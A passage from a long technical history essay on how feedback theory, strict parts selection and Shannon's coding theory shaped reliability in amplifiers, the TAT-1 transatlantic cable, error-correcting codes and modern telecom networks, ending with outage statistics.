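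Bode gave no count of the hours or prototypes his method saved, and he wasn't a neutral judge because he had patented it. But a designer who can calculate the maximum feedback from a skeleton circuit clearly avoids some false starts. Bode also taught the method in courses at Bell Laboratories, and Mindell reports that Bode's manuscript circulated widely during the Second World War among laboratories working on control systems. Engineers still use Bode's straight-line approximations, now called Bode plots.

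The older approach was often good enough for modest designs. Black's amplifiers worked at Morristown before Nyquist published, and Bode granted that instability was often not a serious problem with moderate feedback. The theory mattered most when engineers wanted a lot of feedback over a wide band, as they did for coaxial systems carrying hundreds of calls, because it made such amplifiers much easier to design.

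### What the guarantee assumes

Nyquist's theorem applies to a strictly linear amplifier, which multiplies waves of every size by the same factor. Real tubes are not strictly linear because they overload. Nyquist noted that if the linear calculation predicts instability, a real amplifier with the same gain for small signals will also be unstable, and overload will only limit the size of the oscillation. A prediction of stability is less secure because overload lowers the effective gain, so a burst of noise could make a conditionally stable amplifier oscillate even though it had passed the test.

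The theorem also assumes that the amplifier doesn't change over time. In an ordinary feedback amplifier, aging tubes lower the loop gain, which shrinks the curve and moves it away from the critical point, so the amplifier becomes less accurate but no closer to singing. A replacement tube with unusually high gain is more dangerous, but the gain margin allows for it. Margins cover slow changes like these, but they guarantee nothing if the gain varies about as fast as the signal.

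An engineer must also have the right curve at every frequency that matters. Nyquist gave an example of a simple circuit that appears stable at a gain of 3 when the calculation omits stray capacitance. Any real circuit has a tiny amount of this capacitance, which brings the gain down to zero at extremely high frequencies. When the engineer includes it, the curve encloses the critical point, so the circuit is unstable. Omitting it seems harmless because it affects only frequencies far above any signal.

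Finally, the parts must be intact. If a tube burns out, the loop gain is zero at every frequency and the curve shrinks to a point at the origin. The dead amplifier passes Nyquist's test because it can't oscillate. If the feedback path breaks instead, the amplifier may remain stable, but its gain would rise from 99 to 10,000 in the earlier example with A = 10,000 and b = 0.01. A proof of stability therefore doesn't establish how often an amplifier will fail or whether it is useful.

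### Optimal designs without margins

By the 1970s, control engineers had a design method that looked more powerful than drawing curves. The designer writes down a model of the system and its noise, and a penalty for both errors and the effort spent correcting them, then computes the controller with the lowest average penalty. If the controller can measure every variable in the model directly, the system is guaranteed a phase margin of at least 60 degrees, and its gain can fall by half or rise by any amount without making it unstable.

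In practice many variables can't be measured directly, so engineers add a filter that estimates them from noisy measurements. The combination is called LQG control, after its linear model, quadratic penalty (based on squares) and Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. It is optimal for the model and, under standard conditions, provably stable if the model is exact.

In 1978 John Doyle, then at Honeywell, proved that LQG has no guaranteed margins at all. His counterexample has only two internal variables, one input and one output. Let q be the weight that the designer puts on errors and σ the strength of the noise driving the system, and define

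f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

The system becomes unstable if its true gain is more than 1 + 1/(df) times the assumed gain. When q and σ are both 1, an error of 6% is enough to cause this. When both are 1,000, an error of less than 0.1% is enough, and raising them further can make the margin arbitrarily small. Engineers had often raised q and σ in the hope of making a design less sensitive to errors.

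The proof that LQG is optimal applies to the model, so Doyle's example doesn't contradict it. But no engineer knows a real system's gain perfectly. Some LQG designs have ample margins, but the method doesn't guarantee them. Doyle concluded that engineers using LQG had to test the margins of each design, as those using the older methods already did.

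## Why did electronic equipment come to fail less often?

Engineers reduced breakdowns mainly by using well-tried materials, keeping factories clean and selecting parts very strictly. Feedback theory helped more narrowly, by letting engineers build amplifiers that worked normally while their tubes slowly weakened.

The first transatlantic telephone cable, TAT-1, shows both effects well because its owners could hardly afford to repair it. Bell Laboratories and the British Post Office, which ran Britain's telephones, designed it together, and it opened in September 1956. *Transatlantic Communications* (Kelly and Radley, 1957) introduced a whole journal issue in which the engineers described their work. Mervin Kelly had tried with Black to make a linear vacuum tube in the 1920s.

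### Repeaters on the sea floor

The main crossing ran from Scotland to Newfoundland and used two cables, one for each direction. Each was about 2,240 miles long and had 51 repeaters, many of them more than two miles down. Together the two cables contained 306 tubes and about 6,000 other parts.

*Electron Tubes for the Transatlantic Cable System* (McNally, Metson and colleagues, 1957) reports that the failure of a single tube would stop the system. Lifting the cable to replace a repeater might cost several hundred thousand dollars and interrupt service for a long time. The designers therefore aimed for about 20 years without a failure. A failure would have been more serious after 1963, when the cable, TAT-1, began carrying the Moscow–Washington hotline (Hackaday, *What Lies Beneath the First Transatlantic Communications Cables*, 2016).

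Ordinary tubes were not nearly reliable enough for the cable. An average life of a few thousand hours was acceptable in home entertainment equipment, and some groups of tubes in Bell System repeaters had averaged 50,000 or 60,000 hours by the early 1930s. If each of the cable's 306 tubes failed at a constant rate of once per 5,000 hours, the first failure would come after 16 hours on average. At once per 60,000 hours, it would come after eight days. These figures are rough, because real tubes also wear out, but they are far short of 20 years. According to Wooley (1959), in *Components for Submarine Telephone Cable Repeaters*, the cable's parts had to be orders of magnitude more reliable than conventional systems.

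### What feedback contributed

A tube's transconductance is the change in its output current for each volt of change at its input. It falls as the tube ages, lowering the amplifier's gain. McNally and colleagues reported a life test in which tubes of the type used in the main crossing still had 80% of their original transconductance, on average, after 17 years.

Each repeater had three tubes in series. If the gain of each tube fell to 80% of its original value, a repeater without feedback would lose almost half its gain, or 5.8 decibels. Over 51 repeaters, the total loss would be nearly 300 decibels, and the signal would be inaudible at the far end.

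The designers specified 33 to 34 decibels of feedback, which divides small errors by nearly 50. By Black's formula, the same aging would change the gain of the whole cable by only about 9 decibels. (At the highest frequencies the gain would rise a little, because the returned wave doesn't exactly oppose the input there.) Engineers could correct a change of this size from the shore. They had already worked out ways to offset about 28 decibels of aging in the cable itself on the highest channel.

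Feedback therefore lengthened the useful life of each tube. McNally and colleagues expected reasonably good service even if every tube fell to 65% of its original transconductance, and the worst tube in the 17-year test had fallen only to 69%.

The designers could use Bode's results to calculate how much this steadiness would limit the cable's bandwidth. Given the tubes, the stray capacitance of a long, thin repeater and the time a signal took to go round the loop, 33 to 34 decibels of feedback was possible only up to about 165 kilohertz. The cable's 36 channels filled almost all of that band. Faster tubes would have allowed more channels, and the British repeaters in the shorter link from Newfoundland to Nova Scotia used tubes with about six times the transconductance. But placing the electrodes closer together, which is one way to make a tube faster, also makes a short circuit more likely.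 For the deep crossing, the Bell designers chose slow tubes with widely spaced electrodes and accepted the lower capacity.

They also set margins of 10 decibels and 30 degrees against instability. They conceded, in the collection that Kelly and Radley introduced, that these might look "ultraconservative" given how tightly they controlled the parts, but argued that nobody could get at the repeaters and repairs would be costly. The margins were still narrower than the 15 decibels and 36 degrees in Bode's coaxial example, which had to allow for an adjustable feedback network.

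In the finished repeater, the feedback at the top of the band was slightly below the target. A few more parts would have raised it, but the designers left them out because each was "a potential hazard" and would have added little feedback. They knew from the theory how to make the amplifier steadier, and decided the improvement wasn't worth the extra risk of a breakdown.

### A target that no test could confirm

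For the roughly 6,000 parts other than tubes, the designers wanted to be 90% certain of no failure in 20 years. The formula for a chain of parts gives the failure rate r that this requires:

exp(−6,000 × 20 × r) = 0.9

r = 0.105/120,000 = 0.00000088 per year

This is roughly one failure per 1.1 million part-years, where a part-year is one part working for one year. The designers rounded it to one per million part-years.

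They then estimated that it would take more than 400 years to confirm this rate by testing 6,000 parts. A standard calculation gives the same answer. If parts have failure rate r, the chance that they get through T part-years of testing without a failure is exp(−rT). A clean result is convincing only if worse parts would probably have failed the test. To be 90% confident, an engineer needs a test so long that parts exactly at the limit would pass only 10% of the time:

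exp(−rT) = 0.1

T = 2.3/r = 2.6 million part-years

With 6,000 parts on test, that takes 437 years.

To show with 90% confidence that a system of this kind has a 90% chance of completing its mission without a failure, engineers must test for about 22 times as many part-years as the mission contains, however many parts the system has. They could shorten the test by building more parts, but in this case they would have needed more than 130,000 to finish in 20 years. A single failure during the test would make it longer.

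The tubes had the same problem. A 90% chance that all 306 would last 20 years required a failure rate of no more than about one per 58,000 tube-years. Even if both targets were met, the cable would have only an 81% chance of avoiding both kinds of failure.

Better technology did not remove the difficulty. *SF Submarine Cable System* (Bell System Technical Journal, 1970) gives the targets for a later cable as one failure in 10 billion hours for each part other than a transistor, and five in a billion hours for each transistor. The first target, one failure in 1.1 million years, is almost exactly the one from 1957. *SF Submarine Cable System* also says that it was not feasible to prove such rates in advance by testing.

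### Building parts that last

Since the TAT-1 engineers couldn't measure the failure rate they needed, they tried to remove every cause of failure they could think of.

The designers began with materials. Most of the parts other than tubes do not wear out, so the main dangers were contamination, unstable materials and manufacturing defects. The designers used wire-wound resistors and capacitors made of mica or oiled paper because the Bell System had used them for many years. They rejected newer materials that were better in some ways because those materials lacked a long record. Some of the older parts were bulkier and made the circuit harder to design.

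Capacitors under high voltage do wear out, but engineers could test them faster by raising the voltage. The life of a paper capacitor is inversely proportional to between the fourth and sixth power of the voltage, so doubling the voltage ages it 16 to 64 times as fast. From tests at raised voltages, in which one capacitor failed, the designers calculated a 90% chance that the first capacitor in the cable would wear out after between 16 and 600 years. The range ran from below the 20-year goal to 30 times that goal. The calculation helped rule out a bad capacitor, but it left much to judgement.

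Tests begun around 1940 showed that wax-filled capacitors, which performed well enough at room temperature, deteriorated much faster at the temperature of the sea floor, so the designers chose castor oil instead.

Western Electric, the Bell System's manufacturer, built the repeaters in a separate air-conditioned plant in Hillside, New Jersey. It paid workers by the day instead of by output, trained them before they touched the product, and inspected every item at each step that could affect reliability. Workers wound some coils with extra turns and removed those turns just before assembly, so that the wire left as a connecting lead had never been bent hard. They checked the seals by surrounding them with high-pressure helium and looking for leaks as small as one millilitre in 30 years.

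The company did not treat its other products this way. Its engineers explained that, for most goods, further perfection beyond a certain point isn't worth the money because repairs are cheap. Household radios broke down more often than submarine repeaters partly because few buyers would have paid for a radio made to the same standard.

Bell Laboratories made the tubes itself, and many of the engineers who had developed them supervised the work. By normal commercial standards, 98 or 99% of the tubes would have passed inspection, but McNally and colleagues report that only about one in seven went into a cable. Each tube first ran for 5,000 hours, or seven months, with electrical tests at six points. The engineers also reviewed the history of each group of 28 tubes and rejected all 28 if the group as a whole looked abnormal.

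This long trial run probably mattered a great deal. Of about 4,800 tubes made by then, four had failed in ways that the inspections had not anticipated, all within their first 5,000 hours. If every tube ran for all 5,000 hours, that is one failure per 700 tube-years. At that rate, the cable would have had about nine tube failures in 20 years. The engineers expected none, because such faults usually appear early and the trial run had removed the tubes that had them. The formula exp(−Nrt) assumes that a part's failure rate never changes, so it would not have accounted for this drop in failures after the trial run.

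Engineers made some of their most valuable discoveries by watching tubes for years. After 20,000 hours, a metallic film appeared on the glass of some early tubes. The engineers traced it to magnesium evaporating from the nickel plates and switched to molybdenum. Around 1950, when they made the tubes for a cable from Florida to Cuba, they also made enough for a future Atlantic cable. They never used the Atlantic set, mainly because its leads were plated with tin. Engineers had since found that tin can slowly grow fine metal whiskers, which can cause short circuits.

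Vacuum tubes performed better when they were assembled in cleaner conditions. For the Cuban cable, engineers plotted the performance of the cathode, the heated part that emits electrons, for successive groups of tubes. Performance improved sharply about halfway through production. The records showed that someone had sealed the assembly room's windows and started filtering the air at that point, and nothing else had changed. Performance improved again when production moved from New York City to a cleaner building in New Jersey.

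A tube's reliability could depend on its batch. Britain's early submerged repeaters used commercial SP61 tubes made in 1942, which did far better than expected. Only one failed, after four years, and three had lasted ten years by 1957. Later batches of the SP61 did not reach the same standard, although the circuit theory was the same, and in 1946 the Post Office had to set up a team to develop a replacement.

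### Finding faults that feedback hid

Feedback hides the aging of tubes, so type K repeaters on land had test sockets for checking them. TAT-1's repeaters were under the sea, so its designers needed a way to check the tubes from the shore.

Engineers put a quartz crystal in each repeater's feedback path. At one frequency, the crystal diverted nearly all of the returned signal, so the amplifier worked without feedback and its gain rose by about 25 decibels. The gain at that frequency depended directly on the transconductance of the three tubes. Each repeater had its own crystal frequency, just above the band that carried calls. Engineers on shore could therefore tell whether a repeater's tubes were weakening by comparing its gain at that frequency with its gain at a nearby frequency.

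If each of the three tubes loses 10% of its transconductance, the repeater's gain falls by 2.7 decibels without feedback, but by only about 0.07 decibels with 33.5 decibels of feedback. The smaller change would be nearly impossible to detect, because tests on the Newfoundland–Nova Scotia link showed daily variations of about 0.1 decibels, which the engineers attributed to the measuring equipment, not the cable.

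The crystals also helped locate a dead repeater. The extra gain at each crystal frequency amplified the faint noise in the cable, which produced a row of peaks at the receiving end, one for each repeater. If a repeater died, it no longer passed on noise from the repeaters before it, so their peaks disappeared. A gas-filled tube kept current flowing around a broken heater so that the other repeaters still had power for this test.

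In the British repeaters, feedback could mask the complete failure of one amplifier. Each repeater contained two three-tube amplifiers side by side, sharing one feedback network. The British tubes were faster and had closely spaced electrodes, and McNally and colleagues explain that the second amplifier covered the greater risk of a short circuit. It also compensated for the limited evidence about how long the tubes would last. The Post Office had tested 92 of them for only three years, and its engineers called their life "still a matter for conjecture". Eight had failed mechanically early in the test, though the engineers had since corrected the causes.

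If one of the two amplifiers failed, the feedback network adjusted the other's contribution. For most faults, the total gain changed by less than 0.1 decibels, too little for callers to notice. But the repeater no longer had a backup, so another fault could cut off the signal.

The loss of one amplifier did reduce the repeater's ability to handle strong signals. The repeater overloaded at a level about 5 decibels lower, and one type of distortion rose by about 12 decibels. An ordinary gain test with weak signals would not have revealed the fault, so the Post Office sent strong pulses down the cable. Each repeater distorted them slightly and returned a pulse at a different frequency, and the pulse's arrival time showed which repeater it came from. Engineers could compare the returned pulses with a reference to check that both amplifiers in every repeater were still working.

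With a second amplifier, the British still needed reliable parts. Brockbank, Walker and Welsby (1957) wrote in *Repeater Design for the Newfoundland-Nova Scotia Link* that a repeater is only as reliable as its weakest component, and described much tighter control over the design, manufacture and inspection of every component. Some parts, such as the glands that kept out the sea, had no duplicate.

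### How good was the record?

TAT-1 stayed in service until 1978, two years beyond its intended life, according to WHYY's *This week in science history, dialing across the Atlantic*. Radiomuseum's *175HQ*, a page about the Bell tube on a site for collectors, states that none of these tubes failed in 22 years. The page draws on a description by someone selling one of the tubes, so it is weaker evidence than a maintenance log, but it is consistent with what Bell's engineers wrote earlier. Bell System Technical Journal's *SD Submarine Cable System* (1964) called the flexible repeaters reliable, and McNally and colleagues reported that the 18 tubes in the Cuban cable had run for six years without a failure.

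If the claim is true, the 306 tubes ran for about 6,700 tube-years without failing. Good telephone tubes of the early 1930s, at one failure per 60,000 hours, would have failed nearly 1,000 times over the same period. Assuming a constant failure rate, we can be 90% confident that the 306 tubes had a rate of at most one failure per 2,900 tube-years, at least 400 times lower than that of the earlier tubes.

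But even this record can't show that the tubes met their target of one failure per 58,000 tube-years. Tubes that failed six times as often as the target allowed would have had an even chance of getting through the same 22 years without a failure, so the engineers couldn't tell in 1978 how much of their success was luck.

Telephone service could still fail when every tube worked, because the cable itself could break. Jeremiah Hayes notes in IEEE Canadian Review (2006) that fishing trawlers have broken transatlantic cables several times on the Grand Banks off Newfoundland. Engineers responded by studying how cables lie on the seabed and learning to bury them.

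### Dividing the credit

Feedback and durable parts were both necessary, so it makes little sense to assign each a percentage of the credit. Without feedback, the cable would have drifted until it was unusable as its tubes aged, even if none of them ever burned out. If it had used the land-line tubes of the early 1930s, it would probably have stopped working within weeks, even with feedback.

The 400-fold reduction in dead tubes came from the tube's design and materials, clean assembly rooms, the rejection of six tubes in every seven, and, in part, running the tubes gently. Feedback did not stop welds from breaking or seals from leaking. To run the tubes more gently, Bell's engineers lowered the cathode's temperature from 710 to 670 degrees Celsius after tests suggested that cooler tubes would last longer. They could not keep lowering it, because some tubes became unstable at 610 degrees.

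Feedback may have indirectly helped reduce failures. An amplifier with feedback can tolerate a large fall in transconductance, so its designers can choose tubes for long life instead of constant performance. But feedback uses up gain, and the slow, durable tubes had little to spare, so the designers accepted a narrower band in order to use both.

Statistics was most useful for helping engineers find problems. A control chart revealed the effect of dust. During development, the engineers had found that a tiny current caused by leftover gas was related to a tube's life, so they could reject tubes with too much of this current long before they failed. They put about half a million bits of test data on punched cards to help choose the final tubes. They also used probability theory to set a target and to work out that no affordable test could confirm they had met it. This kept them from being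 overconfident, but it did not make any part last longer.

All of this comes from a small group of very expensive systems, whose owners had unusually strong reasons to avoid repairs. Makers of cheaper equipment could use the same methods, but how far it made sense to do so depended on what a failure cost.

### More channels, longer chains

Transistors eventually replaced tubes, but they were not reliable enough at first. In 1957, Kelly and Radley judged that transistors needed much more work before they could match the constancy and long life of tubes. Bell Laboratories considered transistors for its next transatlantic cable but chose tubes again. No transatlantic cable used transistors until 1970.

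The new cables had many more repeaters because higher frequencies fade faster along a wire. The table uses figures from IEEE Canadian Review, and its last column is calculated for a route of 3,500 nautical miles to make the cables comparable.

| Cable | Year | Voice channels | Nautical miles between repeaters | Repeaters in 3,500 nautical miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAT-1 | 1956 | 36 | 37.5 | 93 in each of two cables |
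| TAT-3 | 1963 | 138 | 20 | 175 |
| TAT-5 | 1970 | 845 | 10 | 350 |
| TAT-6 | 1976 | 4,200 | 5.1 | 686 |

TAT-3 used faster tubes, and its designers followed the British in giving each repeater two amplifiers with a shared feedback network. This redundancy let them use tubes they would not have trusted alone, and they used the extra speed to carry almost four times as many channels.

The designers of TAT-5 kept almost the same failure target for each ordinary part as in 1957, though the cable had more repeaters. Wooley counted about 60 parts in each TAT-1 repeater. If a TAT-5 repeater had as many, and each part just met its target, the chance of 20 years without a failure among them would be about 69%, compared with 90% for TAT-1. The actual parts may have done better than the target. But the designers had clearly used much of the progress to increase capacity, and the new cable cost only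 a third as much per channel-mile as its predecessor. According to the Bell System Technical Journal in 1970, transistors had removed supply voltage as the main constraint, and the need for enough feedback now played a dominant role in limiting the number of channels.

Better analysis helped reduce the number of parts in TAT-6. Giving each repeater separate amplifiers for the two directions would have made the design easier, partly because it avoided a form of singing that involves distortion. *SG Undersea Cable System* (Bell System Technical Journal, 1978) reports that studies showed the designers could solve the problems of using a single amplifier. They chose a single amplifier partly because it needed fewer components, which improved reliability.

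The first transatlantic optical cable, TAT-8, followed in 1988. Its designers now allowed for some failures. According to IEEE Canadian Review, the cable was required to last 25 years with an average of three component failures, and its repeaters carried spare lasers that staff on shore could switch on.

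## What did Shannon's theory promise, and how was the gain used?

Better repeaters let the Bell System put more calls on each cable, but noise limits how much data any channel can carry, however good the equipment at its ends. Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories published a general theory of this limit in 1948, including a proof that engineers can make errors as rare as they like at any data rate below it. Engineers took almost fifty years to get close to the limit in practice, and have used much of the gain to send more data.

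The theory grew out of practical work. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) wrote that new modulation methods had intensified interest in the subject because they could trade extra bandwidth for a better signal-to-noise ratio. He built on papers by Ralph Hartley and Nyquist.

### The coding theorem

The limit is the channel capacity. Costello and Forney (2006), in *Channel Coding*, give the formula for a channel with ordinary random noise:

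C = W log₂(1 + S/N) bits per second

W is the bandwidth in hertz, and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power.

A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3 kilohertz and a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels, or 1,000 to 1, has a capacity of 3,000 × log₂(1,001), or about 30,000 bits a second. Doubling the signal power would add only about 3,000 bits a second.

Now take a channel that carries ones and zeros and flips 1% of them at random. Its capacity is

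1 + 0.01 log₂ 0.01 + 0.99 log₂ 0.99 = 0.92 bits per use

The obvious way to reduce errors on this channel is to send each bit three times and let the receiver take a majority vote. The vote is wrong only if noise flips at least two of the three copies, which happens 0.03% of the time. But the sender must use the channel three times for each bit of data, and reducing errors further takes more copies.

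| Method | Data bits per use of the channel | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Send each bit once | 1 | 1% |
| Send each bit three times | 0.33 | 0.03% |
| Send each bit five times | 0.20 | 0.001% |
| Best possible codes | just under 0.92 | as few as desired |

Shannon proved that a sender can keep the data rate just under 0.92 and still make errors as rare as desired, by encoding long blocks of data together. Repetition protects each bit separately, and it makes errors very rare only at a very low data rate. No code can make errors as rare as desired at a rate above 0.92.

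The 0.92 can be derived by counting. In a block of 10,000 bits, the noise flips about 100, and there are roughly 2⁸⁰⁸ likely patterns of flips, so each message can arrive as any of about 2⁸⁰⁸ blocks. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible blocks, which leaves room for about 2⁹¹⁹² messages whose noisy versions don't overlap. A block can therefore carry about 9,192 bits of data, or 0.92 per bit sent. If the sender uses many more messages than that, their noisy versions overlap and the receiver often has to guess.

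Like Nyquist's theorem, this guarantee has conditions. The channel must be working, the noise must follow the assumed statistics, and the blocks must be long. Peter Elias showed in 1955 that at a fixed rate below capacity, the chance of error can fall exponentially with block length. Doubling the length then roughly squares the chance of error, for example from one in a thousand to one in a million, but the receiver has to wait twice as long for the block to arrive.

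### A proof without a usable code

Shannon's proof shows that good codes exist without constructing one. It considers codes chosen at random and shows that their average chance of error is tiny if the blocks are long enough, so at least one of them must be good. Elias later showed that nearly all of them are almost as good as the best.

Random codes are hard to decode. They have no pattern, so the obvious way to decode one is to compare the received block with the codeword for every possible message. With 1,000 bits of data there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ messages, a 302-digit number and far too many for any computer to store or search. Good codes were plentiful, but engineers needed one with enough structure to decode quickly, and the structured codes they knew how to decode fell far short of Shannon's limit.

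### From Hamming codes to turbo codes

Richard Hamming, Shannon's colleague at Bell Laboratories, devised the first important family of codes. The best known adds three check bits to every four bits of data. Each check bit covers a different group of data bits, so the pattern of failed checks shows which bit flipped, if only one did. On the channel that flips 1% of bits, a block is decoded incorrectly about 0.2% of the time. Sending each of the four bits three times lowers that to 0.12% but takes twelve bits instead of seven.

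Engineers measure a code's distance from Shannon's limit as the extra signal power it needs above the theoretical minimum at the same data rate and bandwidth. The table uses Costello and Forney's figures, with the Hamming gap calculated from the improvement they report. The last row gives the gap at one error per million bits, and the other rows give it at one per 100,000.

| Code | Gap to the limit | Power compared with the minimum |
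|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 decibels | 6 times |
| Hamming code with 31-bit blocks (1950) | 7.5 decibels | 5.6 times |
| NASA's combined code (Voyager, 1977) | 2.5 decibels | 1.8 times |
| Turbo code (1993) | 0.7 decibels | 1.2 times |
| Low-density parity-check code (by 2006) | 0.04 decibels | 1.01 times |

Reed-Solomon codes, from 1960, work on groups of bits instead of single bits. The version on the Voyager spacecraft sends blocks of 255 eight-bit groups, of which 223 carry data, and the receiver can correct up to 16 wrong groups in each block. A group counts as one error whether one or all eight of its bits are wrong, so the code handles bursts of errors well. NASA paired it with a convolutional code, a type that Elias invented, in which each transmitted bit depends on several recent data bits. The convolutional decoder tends to make mistakes in bursts, and the Reed-Solomon decoder corrects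 most of them.

By 1971 some specialists thought coding theory was exhausted. At a workshop in Florida that year, Ned Weldon gave what became known as the "coding is dead" talk. Irwin Jacobs stood up at the back, held out an integrated circuit, and said this was the future of coding. Costello and Forney estimate that by 2006 electronics were about a million times faster than in 1971, so engineers could use decoders that had once been unthinkable.

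One of these, the low-density parity-check (LDPC) code, already existed in 1971. Robert Gallager, a student of Elias, had invented it in the early 1960s. Each check in an LDPC code covers only a few of the bits in a long block. The decoder starts with an estimate of how likely each bit is to be a one, uses the checks to revise the estimates, and repeats this many times. The method was too demanding for the hardware of the time, and researchers largely forgot it for thirty years.

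Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima announced turbo codes in 1993. Their encoder processes the data twice with a simple code, the second time in scrambled order. Two decoders, one for each version, repeatedly exchange new information about each bit. The result was so much better than anything before it that some listeners thought "they must have made a 3 dB error", but other laboratories confirmed it within a year. Researchers then rediscovered LDPC codes, found a way to calculate how much noise a given design could tolerate, and used it to choose better designs.

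Berrou was a professor of circuit design who wondered whether decoding the same data repeatedly might keep improving the result. As with Black's amplifier, the invention worked before anyone had a full theory of it. Even in 2006, the proof that LDPC codes can get arbitrarily close to capacity covered only channels that lose symbols without corrupting them. The gap of 0.04 decibels on ordinary noisy channels came from a simulation with blocks of ten million bits. *Challenges and some new directions in channel coding* (2015) cites a later advance, Erdal Arıkan's polar codes, which provably reach capacity on a broad class of channels.

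Shannon's theorem still helped a great deal. Researchers knew from it that a large improvement was possible, and its proof gave them reason to look for long codes that resemble random ones. They can also use the theorem to judge when to stop looking, because no future code could cut the power used by a turbo code 0.7 decibels from the limit by more than about 15%.

A code can operate close to capacity and still make too many errors for some uses. As the signal gets stronger, the error rate of a typical turbo code falls steeply until it is somewhat below one error per 100,000 bits, and then falls more slowly. Designers who need a much lower error rate have to modify the code or add a second one.

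### Fewer errors or more data

A designer can use the same code to reduce errors or to send more data. The Mariner spacecraft of 1969 used a code that turned every 6 bits of data into 32 transmitted bits. Without a code, a certain amount of energy per data bit gives one error in 100,000 bits. Costello and Forney's formula gives about one error in a trillion bits for the Mariner code at the same energy per data bit. The designer could instead keep the error rate at one in 100,000 and send 2.4 times as much data with the same transmitter.

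Mariner's designers accepted far more errors than either of these, about one in every 200 bits. At that error rate the code gained only 2.2 decibels, enough to send 1.7 times as much data.

Telephone modem makers used better codes mainly to increase speed. The first international modem standard with coding, in 1986, ran at 9,600 bits a second, and the V.34 standard of 1994 eventually reached 33,600. V.34's main code and a related technique called shaping together gained about 4.8 decibels. At a fixed error rate, that gain allowed about 1.6 extra bits per symbol, or about 5,500 extra bits a second at the modem's highest symbol rate. V.34 could exceed the 30,000 bits a second of the earlier example because it used slightly more bandwidth and, at top speed, needed a cleaner line. Later modems went faster by sending data directly over the telephone network's digital backbone, a different channel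 with a higher capacity.

Mobile networks automatically turn improvements into speed. *Physical layer procedures (FDD)*, a 3G standard from 3GPP, the body that writes the mobile standards, requires the phone to report the fastest setting at which a block of data would fail no more than 10% of the time. The 4G rule in 3GPP's *7.2.3 Channel Quality Indicator (CQI) definition* has the same limit.

The network can tolerate a 10% failure rate because it resends failed blocks. If attempts failed independently, only one block in 10,000 would fail four times in a row, and receivers do better by combining the failed copies. *New Radio Physical Layer Abstraction for System-Level Simulations of 5G Networks* (2020) tested the 10% rule in a simulated 5G network. Up to 4% of blocks failed, but no packets were missing at the application level at distances of up to 70 metres.

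Accepting some failures can also increase the average amount of data delivered. In a made-up example, a fast setting carries 1,000 bits per block and fails 10% of the time, while a slow one carries 800 and almost never fails. The slow setting delivers about 800 bits per block on average and the fast one delivers 900, though some of its data arrives later.

*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Radio Access Networks* (2025) describes the feedback loop that keeps the failure rate near its target. After each success, the base station raises its estimate of the channel's quality a little, and after each failure it lowers the estimate by more. With a 10% target, the downward step must be nine times the upward one, so one failure cancels nine successes. If engineers install a better receiver, blocks fail less often, the estimate rises, and the base station chooses faster settings until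 about 10% of blocks fail again. Unless someone changes the target, users get more speed and the same rate of first-attempt failures.

5G also has a mode for messages that have to arrive almost immediately, when there may be no time to resend. 3GPP's *38.300 v19.3.0* includes a table for a target of one failed block in 100,000, along with slower settings for sending data more reliably. Engineers working with the same theory chose both this target and the usual one, which is faster but allows 10,000 times as many first-attempt failures.

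Compact discs, whose standard dates from 1980, needed strong error correction because a player can't get a second copy of data damaged by a scratch. The designers used two Reed-Solomon codes, which together add one check symbol for every three data symbols.

Deep-space engineers eventually used the gain from coding to reduce errors too. When the main antenna of the Galileo spacecraft failed to open on the way to Jupiter, engineers reprogrammed the onboard computers with a much stronger code, which made a much weaker signal usable. According to Costello and Forney, this rescued the mission. The new code could hold errors to about one in five million bits, compared with Mariner's one in 200, using only 2.4 decibels more energy per bit than the minimum Shannon's theory allows.

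Little of this kind of gain is left in ordinary mobile links. In *Has The Physical Layer Matured?*, Shafi, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured 5G cells with strong signals and found that they operated close to the capacity bound, after allowing for control data and other overheads. Better shaping of the signal could save at most 1.53 decibels. The 6G baseline largely reuses 5G's coding and modulation and adds wider channels. Shafi and colleagues expect most of the remaining improvement to come from using many antennas to create extra channels, rather than from refining each link. Most of these researchers work for companies that make chips or network equipment, which have little reason to play down what better links could offer.

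*Towards a Unified Coding Scheme for 6G* (2026) still finds shortcomings in the 5G codes and compares improved LDPC and polar codes as replacements. Even so, engineers have learned from the capacity limit where large gains are no longer possible, as they did from Bode's limits for amplifiers.

### What takes networks down

An error in a few bits is different from an outage, in which customers can't use the service at all. Since 1992, US telephone companies have had to report outages affecting more than 30,000 customers. Kuhn (1997), a computer scientist at NIST, analysed the first two years of these reports and measured each outage in customer-minutes, the number of customers affected multiplied by the length of the outage.

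| Cause | Outages | Share of customer-minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Overloads | 18 | 44% |
| Acts of nature | 32 | 18% |
| Errors by other people, mostly cable cuts | 73 | 14% |
| Errors by telephone company staff | 77 | 14% |
| Hardware failures | 56 | 7% |
| Software failures | 44 | 2% |
| Vandalism | 3 | 1% |

None of the categories is for noise or bit errors. This is partly because companies only had to report outages above a threshold, which a noisy line to one house would never reach. But it also means that better codes would have prevented few, if any, of the large outages.

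The share for overloads is probably too high. An overload blocks new calls without cutting off existing ones, yet the reports count every customer the equipment serves. If we leave overloads out, human error accounts for half of the remaining customer-minutes. Kuhn thought larger networks could prevent most overloads, but companies had settled on a balance between cost and the service customers would accept.

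European data for 2024 also show that most of the damage came from causes other than noise. Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins (2025), in *Telecom Security Incidents 2024*, compiled 188 major incidents for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Together these cost users 1,743 million hours of service. Natural events caused 35% of the loss, system failures 31%, human errors 23% and malicious acts 11%. Faulty software changes cost about 520 million user hours, more than any other technical cause. Cable cuts cost 331 million, and eight incidents involving floods cost 318 million. (One incident can have several technical causes.)

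Software looks much worse in the European data than in Kuhn's study, partly because Kuhn counted botched updates as human error. Counting them as software failures would raise software's share from 2% to about 8%. In the European data, faulty changes and software bugs together account for up to 38%. The networks and reporting rules differ too much for a precise comparison, but a modern network clearly depends heavily on its software.

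Naydenov and colleagues also report that users lost about as many hours in 2024 as ten years earlier, although the number of reported incidents had risen. They suggest that networks may have become more resilient. The evidence is weak, because countries have changed their reporting thresholds and the total swings widely. In 2023 it was 3,906 million hours, most of them lost to faulty software changes. 5G arrived during that decade with newer codes, but there is no sign that the codes themselves reduced outages.

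They couldn't have done much, because a cut cable has a capacity of zero and Shannon's theorem guarantees reliable communication only at rates below capacity. Calls can get through only if there is another route.

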